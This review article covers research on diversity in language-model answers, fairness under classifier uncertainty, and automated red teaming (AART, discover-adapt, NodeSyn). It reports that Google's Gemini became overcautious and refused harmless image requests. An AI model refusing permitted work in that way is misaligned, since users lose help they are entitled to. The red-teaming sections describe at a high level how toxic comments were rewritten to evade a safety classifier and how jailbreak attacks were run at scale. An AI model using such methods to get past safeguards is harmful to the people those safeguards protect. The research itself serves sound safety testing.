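The team also asked people to compare answers side by side. In 89.5% of ratings, they found zero-shot CCSV's answers more diverse than the baseline's, and in 91.8% they found them more helpful. Much of this is unsurprising, since most baseline answers contained no names. On a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, zero-shot CCSV had an average diversity score of 0.84, against 0.59 for standard five-shot prompting and 0.46 for the Constitutional AI version. Of the 30 raters, 16 were in Latin America, 10 in Southeast Asia and 4 in Central Europe, and two thirds were 30 or younger.

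A second set of prompts asked about culture, such as favourite cities, cuisines or wedding dresses. The team left the method's prompts and examples unchanged. It relied on human ratings because the automated scores only work for people. Five-shot CCSV scored 1.09 for diversity, zero-shot CCSV 0.47 and Constitutional AI 0.36. Standard five-shot prompting fell to 0.08. Its examples were lists of singers, actors, scientists, anthropologists and authors, which evidently gave the model little help with cuisines. This is the best evidence for the team's view that asking for critiques generalises better than supplying example answers.

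### Requests that should not produce a mixed list

Someone who asks for female musicians does not want men on the list, but may still welcome women of different ethnicities. Lahoti and colleagues tested such requests, along with similar ones for African American people. The two versions of CCSV came closest to meeting the stated limit while varying everything else. Standard five-shot prompting was the worst at naming only women when asked for women. Ordinary prompts kept to the limit well but produced little ethnic variety.

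These requests state the limit openly, but often it is only implied. In February 2024, Google had to withdraw a Gemini app feature that handled such cases badly, about three weeks after the app began generating images of people. Some of its pictures showed people of colour as Nazi soldiers. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that over-representation can also mislead.

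Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people while it worked on a fix. Michigan Public (2024) reported that chief executive Sundar Pichai, in a note to staff, called the biased responses "completely unacceptable" and promised new product guidelines and better launch procedures.

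Google's account mentions neither Lahoti nor CCSV, which works on text. The episode still shows a gap in the 2023 test. The team did not test whether CCSV would recognise when history narrows the plausible answers, as it does for a request for a German soldier in 1943, even if the request doesn't mention ethnicity. CCSV's critique step prompts the model to say how the answer "lacks diversity", which presupposes a fault. Only the vote offers some protection, because there the model also judges which draft best answers the question.

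### Who decides what is diverse enough

Lahoti and colleagues decline to define an ideally diverse answer, saying this is beyond the scope of their paper. They also gave raters no definition, to avoid imposing their own. Their scores are less neutral, because entropy is highest when every group has an equal share, regardless of the profession or the groups' shares of the population. Entropy also depends on which categories someone chooses to count.

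Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that whether variety in a model's answers is good or bad depends on the purpose. A factual question needs one consistent answer, while brainstorming needs many different ones. When the aim is fair representation, uniform answers can leave out whole groups, a point for which Dhingra cites the 2023 paper. Many requests serve several purposes at once. One of the 2023 prompts asks for people who "have been influential in their field". For physicists, the answer is partly a matter of fact, and reflects a long history of excluding women. A list with equal numbers of men and women could omit men who were more influential than some of the women on it, while a strict ranking might include no women. CCSV leaves this choice to the model's critiques and votes.

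Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that the knowledge graph is a weakness. It may cover some groups poorly or hold outdated information, and "other" is a crude label for everyone who is neither male nor female. The team considered only gender and ethnicity. They defend automated scoring as fast and consistent, and note that it correlated with the human ratings. Even with that correlation, the labels could still be wrong for groups the database barely covers.

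Lahoti and her colleagues tested one family of models, in English only. They say they wanted to propose a first way to measure and widen the range of people models name, not to rank models. They accept that smaller models may be too weak to criticise their own answers usefully, and that no model can name people who were missing from its training data.

A more practical objection is the amount of computation CCSV needs. If the vote also uses five samples, one round takes 16 outputs, compared with three for a first answer, one critique and one rewrite. Lahoti and colleagues point out that pooling critiques achieves similar gains in fewer rounds. They also suggest running CCSV in advance to produce training examples, so that a model could learn to give varied answers on the first attempt. That would remove the extra computation for each user, but they did not try it.

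### Newer models have different defaults

By 2025, models often described a woman by default. Van der Linden and colleagues had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium invent more than 1.5 million American workers in 41 occupations, and compared them with official labour statistics. They measured entropy across thousands of answers about the same occupation, whereas Lahoti and colleagues measured it within each list. Average gender entropy ranged from 0.15 for Mistral to 0.45 for Gemini, compared with 0.66 in the real workforce. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender.

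That gender did not always match the majority in the real workforce. Women make up 23% of American chefs, but all four models produced mostly female chefs. Gemini made 85% of its software developers women, compared with 20% in reality. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that efforts to promote diversity overcorrected.

An entropy score can look realistic even when a model nearly leaves out one group and over-represents another, because entropy doesn't depend on which groups are large or small. Gemini's average entropy for race was 1.26, close to the workforce's 1.32, yet Gemini made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic. All four models under-represented Black workers, by about 11 percentage points in a typical occupation.

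*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in stories that ten models wrote about people in 106 occupations. Women were at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, and men in only five. Yet the ranking of occupations from most female to most male was closer to people's stereotypes than to labour statistics. Chen and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful and harmless caused the shift towards women, because the older GPT-2 XL, which had no such training, made 82% of its main characters male. This comparison is only suggestive, since GPT-2 XL differs from the newer models in many other ways.

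Models can diversify invented people more easily than real ones, because inventing someone doesn't require information about actual people. Studies of academic authors found answers closer to the existing mix. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) reports that the gender balance of recommended scholars almost exactly matched the real one, in which men dominate. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) found that the names three models made up when attributing papers broadly mirrored the ethnic mix in a large set of academic papers, although English and other Western names, along with Japanese and Korean ones, appeared about 1.5 times as often as expected. Whether this is a success depends on whether the aim is to reflect a profession or to widen the range of people a reader hears about.

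Answers to questions about culture can vary even less. In *MAKIEval* (2025), one model answered an English prompt about American books with *To Kill a Mockingbird* in 499 of 500 attempts. Asking about a country in its own language raised the average number of different answers from 23.6 to 26.5, though there were many exceptions.

Some models still often name nobody. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) put 2,400 questions to four models with web search, asking for estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers in European markets. At least 25.8% of the answers named an individual, with rates ranging from 9.3% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 38.0% for Grok 4.5. Declining to name a local estate agent may be sensible caution, but under the 2023 scoring rule it would count as a complete lack of diversity.

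Later researchers have reused the 2023 questions more readily than the method. *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025) used them to test GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama models. Its method adds cues from several languages and cultures to a prompt and combines the answers. Simply asking for diversity had done little for Flan-PaLM's scores, but it helped slightly on most of the models in this study. The study compared its method with several others, but not with CCSV.

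Du, Luu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* that a single model may lack the knowledge to correct its own deep-seated stereotypes. They instead have several different models debate or act as a committee. The committee cut a measure of age bias from 0.24 to 0.09. CCSV's five critiques all come from one model and may share its limitations, but a lower bias score does not show that a committee would name a wider range of people.

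## Finding where models fail, from classifier uncertainty to red teaming

ARL and the collective-critiques and self-voting method both aim to improve a model's output. Lahoti has also worked on finding the cases a model gets wrong, so that someone can step in or fix the model. This work began with classifiers, whose predictions are either right or wrong, and moved to language models, which may fail only when a tester asks a particular question.

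### Which errors should be equal between groups

A classifier can be wrong about someone for two reasons. People with practically identical records may turn out differently, and then no model can get them all right. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or overlap in the data. The model may also have been trained on too few similar people. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce.

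Group fairness definitions such as equalised odds count both epistemic and aleatoric errors. In *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021) argue that fairness methods should equalise only the epistemic errors. A model cannot remove aleatoric errors, so it can equalise them between groups only by changing decisions about other people, including some whose cases are clear. In an artificial example from the paper, two classifiers each reach 80% accuracy. A third, constrained to have equal false positive rates, reaches 68% and rejects many people who clearly should be accepted.

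To tell the two kinds of error apart, Ali and colleagues train many classifiers and keep those that are nearly as accurate as the best one. If these disagree about a person, the case is ambiguous, because the outcome depends on which of several similarly accurate models the developer chose. If they all agree but are wrong, the method treats the error as noise and leaves it alone.

For each decision, the method then picks one of the classifiers at random, with probabilities that make the groups' error rates in the ambiguous cases as equal as possible. Suppose one classifier wrongly rejects women 30 percentage points more often than men, and another wrongly rejects men 10 points more often than women. Using the first for a quarter of decisions and the second for the rest makes the two gaps cancel out, since 0.25 × 30 = 0.75 × 10.

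The table shows how many percentage points more often three classifiers wrongly predicted reoffending for black defendants than for white defendants in the COMPAS data. A negative number means this error was more common for white defendants. About half of all defendants counted as ambiguous.

| Classifier | All defendants | Ambiguous cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 19 | 11 | 0.66 |
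| Equal errors overall | −2 | −34 | 0.66 |
| Equal errors in ambiguous cases | 14 | 1 | 0.66 |

The method nearly closes the gap it targets, but most of the overall gap remains. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the errors the method ignores are noise. Ali and colleagues assume that their classifiers are flexible enough to capture the patterns in the data. But they used linear classifiers in their tests on real data, and these may all make the same mistake because they are too simple. The re-arrest labels may also be racially biased, in which case the classifiers could agree with one another and still reproduce that bias.

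Equalising all false positives did not reduce accuracy on COMPAS, which weakens the case for ignoring some of them. The case is stronger in data on New York police stops, where equalising them all cut accuracy from 0.75 to 0.65. The new method kept accuracy at 0.73, but narrowed the racial gap in ambiguous cases only from 25 points to 18.

### A second model that predicts the first one's mistakes

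Disagreement between models is also central to the Risk Advisor, which is designed to warn of a classifier's mistakes once it is in use. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2021) describe it in *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning*. In one of their examples of misplaced confidence, an image classifier mislabelled a picture of a garment with 94% confidence after training on hardly any similar pictures.

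The Risk Advisor is a second model that learns from the classifier's training examples to predict whether the classifier got each one wrong. It needs those examples and the classifier's predictions, but not access to the classifier's internal workings, so a company can add it to any type of classifier.

It consists of ten separate predictors, each built from decision trees with different random choices. For a new case, predictor $m$ gives a probability $p_m$ that the classifier is wrong. Let $\bar{p}$ be the average of the ten, and let $H$ be the entropy of a probability, which runs from 0 bits for a certain answer to 1 bit for even odds. Then

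$$\text{aleatoric}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_m H(p_m), \qquad \text{epistemic}=H(\bar{p})-\text{aleatoric}.$$

If all ten predictors give 50%, aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit, and epistemic uncertainty is zero because they agree. This happens when the classifier was right about some near-identical people and wrong about others. If five predictors give 0% and five give 100%, no individual prediction is uncertain, so aleatoric uncertainty is zero. But the average is still 50%, so epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit. Such disagreement is typical of cases unlike those in the training data.

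The Risk Advisor can also learn that a classifier keeps failing in the same place because it is too simple for the task. The average probability of error, $\bar{p}$, is then high. Each signal points to a different remedy:

| High value | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric uncertainty | Similar people have different outcomes | Abstain and let a person decide |
| Epistemic uncertainty | Few similar cases in the training data | Collect such cases and retrain; meanwhile, let a person decide |
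| Average probability of error | The classifier is too simple | Build a more capable one |

Handing a person a case that could go either way helps only if that person knows something that isn't in the record. Lahoti and colleagues tested abstention by replacing the classifier's decision with the correct answer. Their results therefore show how well the Risk Advisor chooses cases to hand over, but not how well people would decide them.

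The Risk Advisor ranks cases by overall risk using the sum of $\bar{p}$ and $H(\bar{p})$. This sum is 1.5 when the predicted chance of failure is 50%, but only 1 when the predictors are certain of a mistake, because certainty adds no entropy. A case with a 100% chance of failure therefore ranks the same as one with a chance of about 23%. Lahoti and colleagues note that the score is neither a probability nor an entropy, and justify it by its results.

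The risk score performed well overall in tests on nine datasets and six types of classifier. When a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, predicted incomes from census data, the risk score identified its mistakes with an AUC of 0.87. The forest's own uncertainty measure scored 0.75, and Trust Score, the main earlier method that works with any classifier, scored 0.71. On images, the risk score did only slightly better than the classifier's own confidence, or no better.

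The largest practical gain came on heart disease data. The team trained a simple classifier on patients from Cleveland, then applied it to patients from Britain, Hungary and Switzerland as well. Accuracy on the unfamiliar patients was about 0.6. The team then used the Risk Advisor to pick the cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty from a reserve of labelled cases for retraining. Adding 20% of the reserve raised accuracy to 0.9. Other ways of choosing cases reached only around 0.7, even when they added 40% of the reserve. Gains on the census and law school data were smaller.

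The weakest result bears directly on fairness. In one test, the training data included only men's census records, while the test data also included women's. Epistemic uncertainty should have been higher for the women, but its AUC for distinguishing them from the men ranged from 0.48 to 0.57 across four types of classifier. That is close to guessing, although the paper's text describes every AUC as above 0.5. The Risk Advisor did better on law students, with AUCs of 0.68 to 0.72 for recognising black students after training on white students alone. Evidently, a group can be missing from the training data without its records looking unusual, in which case the Risk Advisor gives little warning.

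The Risk Advisor also depends on the classifier making mistakes during training. A classifier that has memorised its training examples gets almost all of them right, which leaves the Risk Advisor little to learn from.

### AART: generating tests for a new product

The Risk Advisor is trained on correct answers, but a request to a chatbot rarely has just one. Red teaming, a common way to find a language model's failures, means deliberately trying to make the model produce harmful output. Human testers are expensive, get tired and have to read disturbing material. The questions they write for one product may also miss the risks of the next.

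Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *AART*, use a language model to write the questions. Bhaktipriya Radharapu is the first of the four Google authors and Lahoti the last. The method has four stages:

1. **Defining.** Developers decide what the test should cover, such as kinds of harm, forms of writing and parts of the world. A language model expands each of these into a long list.
2. **Scoping.** People correct and shorten the lists, then decide how many test prompts each topic should get.
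3. **Generating.** The model receives one kind of harm along with a few randomly chosen formats and regions, and writes prompts that combine them. It also labels each prompt and explains how it fits the request.
4. **Reviewing.** Developers use the labels to see what the set covers, without having to annotate every prompt by hand.

The team demonstrated AART on an imaginary writing tool with users worldwide, where the main concern was dangerous and illegal activity. They skipped the scoping stage to show the full range of the model's output. The unedited lists show why that stage matters, because the serious crimes and dangers included circuses and climate change, and one "format" was a stray sentence introducing further examples.

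This run produced 3,269 prompts. The team counted how often keywords for the three things the test was meant to cover appeared, relative to the number of prompts. They did the same for four existing datasets and for an automated baseline adapted from a 2022 method by Ethan Perez and colleagues. The table includes the largest of the human-written datasets.

| Source of prompts | Prompts | Policy concepts | Formats | Regions |
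|---|---|---|---|---|
| AART | 3,269 | 0.384 | 0.148 | 0.410 |
| Adapted automated rival | 3,899 | 0.210 | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| Anthropic's human red teamers | 38,961 | 0.032 | 0.006 | 0.016 |

These figures favour AART because the keywords came from the same lists used to steer its generation stage. The rival had no such lists. None of its four instructions mentioned regions, so its score of zero there doesn't show what it could do if asked, and only one asked for different forms of writing. Anthropic's testers had worked on a different system with different aims. The comparison does support the narrower point that an old test set may not suit a new product.

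Keyword counts also miss many relevant prompts, such as a request for a poem when the keyword is "poems" or a prompt set in Rome when the keyword is "southern Europe". The team therefore reviewed 120 prompts by hand and judged 92.5% good. The intended harm appeared in 99.2%, the intended region in 96.7% and a sensible format in 85.0%. For each of these three dimensions, the sample had 20 prompts with a matching keyword and 20 without, so the percentages don't carry over directly to the whole set. Radharapu and colleagues do not report how many people judged each prompt or how often the judges agreed.

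The team did not report running the prompts on a target model, which is a larger gap in the evidence. Their results show that AART covers many topics, but not that it uncovers more failures than human testers or the rival method. They write that AART found problems that human testing had missed and helped them launch several products more safely, but they give no figures for either claim.

### Repetition, and who complains about it

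In *SAGE-RT*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024) criticise AART for "mode collapse", a tendency to keep returning to a few patterns. They present their own pipeline, SAGE, as a way to generate more varied data. The paper comes from Enkrypt AI, which has a commercial interest in the comparison. The company describes SAGE as proprietary and has used it in work on a language model called Jamba. In *Turn pre-release red teaming into a release gate and a training signal*, it advertises testing to leading AI labs.

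The paper's main text includes no test of AART, but AART's own results partly support the criticism. Radharapu and colleagues reported that many prompts opened with the same phrase about avoiding punishment instead of asking for the intended format. Thirteen formats appeared in only one prompt each. Five regions accounted for 53.4% of all regional keywords, one of them Micronesia, which few developers would prioritize. Developers could correct some of this at the scoping stage by changing the mix, but a model's tendency to reuse phrases is harder to remove.

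### Looking for harms that nobody listed

AART can only cover the harms that its users or its language model list. In *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) make the related criticism that AART needs experts whenever someone adds a new subject area. Their method, discover-adapt, looks for toxic comments that get past a safety classifier, a model that labels text as harmful or acceptable. A successful comment must also be harmful in a way that the starting examples were not.

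In the discover step, Google's PaLM 2 language model suggests kinds of toxicity, based either on a given comment or on general knowledge of online forums. In the adapt step, it rewrites the comment to include one of these kinds while making the toxicity harder to detect. The team tried the method on Perspective, a free toxicity classifier. They hid one of five harm types at a time, gave the method 25 comments that didn't contain that type, and checked whether the rewritten comments did.

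When the hidden type was attacks on people's identity, 21.6% of the rewritten comments fooled Perspective and 26.0% were of the hidden type, but only 5.0% met both conditions. Polyjuice, an older tool that makes smaller edits, fooled Perspective 43.6% of the time but met both conditions in only 2.8% of cases. No method in the main comparison met both conditions as much as 6% of the time for any harm type. Discover-adapt had the highest rate for three of the five types, but by small margins. The team scored samples of 50 comments, so the difference between 5.0% and 2.8% is about one comment.

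PaLM 2 also judged which harm type each comment belonged to. It was right 76% to 86% of the time on comments that people had already labelled, so its mistakes could easily outnumber the successful attacks. The hidden types were all well-known categories, such as threats and insults, which are easier to find than a harm nobody has named. Lal and colleagues conclude that automated methods still need significant human help. They shared the generated attacks with the Perspective team for further training.

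### Automated safety testing in 2025 and 2026

Recent work at Google keeps the staged approach but also counts failures. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) breaks a sensitive subject into three levels of increasingly specific topics. Experts largely agreed on the first two levels but often disagreed on the third, so the team trained a model on 2,576 expert-written examples to generate it. Another model searches for published sources on each topic and records which countries and social groups they mention. The test questions combine the topics with this information, which ties them to documented harms more closely than AART's lists did.

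The team asked four leading models, unnamed in the paper, questions about medical advice and self-harm. Failure rates were up to five times as high as with questions written by people, and the third level of detail raised them further. But a high failure rate can also mean that the questions are unusual, and the rate depends on what counts as failing. In the medical test, a model failed only if it answered without any warning or statement of its role, so specific medical instructions with a disclaimer passed. A language model graded the answers, and human reviewers found errors in 60 of the 700 results they checked.

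Other researchers start from a fixed list of harmful requests and try many ways of getting a model to comply. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) used a shared framework, OpenRT, to run 27 automated attacks on each of 240 harmful behaviours, for 6,480 combinations. All but one of the attacks work without access to the model's internals. This tests a model's defences more thoroughly than AART does, but only for harms already on the list. *SSP-Bench* (2026) aims for breadth, using a language model to write short, direct requests based on earlier red-teaming data and reports of real AI incidents.

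Keeping tests varied remains difficult, especially when developers train one model to attack another. Rewarding the attacking model only for success encourages it to repeat what works. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other in three runs. By the end, the attacks on any one behaviour had 61% to 63% of their original variety, while the success rate against the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two runs variety rose at first, so a short trial could have missed the problem. Tava did not test a reward for variety. The exact figures are less certain because Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results.

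An earlier paper, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), treats variety and effectiveness as separate aims. It first generates a wide range of attacks, few of which work, and then trains a model to make them effective. This produced more varied attacks that succeeded almost as often. But the method relies on automated graders, and researchers have no agreed measure of variety for comparing such methods.

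In *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025), people who build AI systems most often said they wanted synthetic data to be diverse and to resemble real data. Many doubted that it could match what real users write, and one stressed that it inevitably reflects the limits of the model that produced it. AART shares this weakness because a single language model supplied both its lists and its prompts.

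The evidence that Google used AART dates from 2023. Besides the team's remark about product launches, Google Research cited AART in November 2023 as an example of how it generates safety tests at scale. The team also planned to publish the demonstration prompts as a dataset. It is unclear whether Google or anyone else still uses the method or the dataset in 2026.
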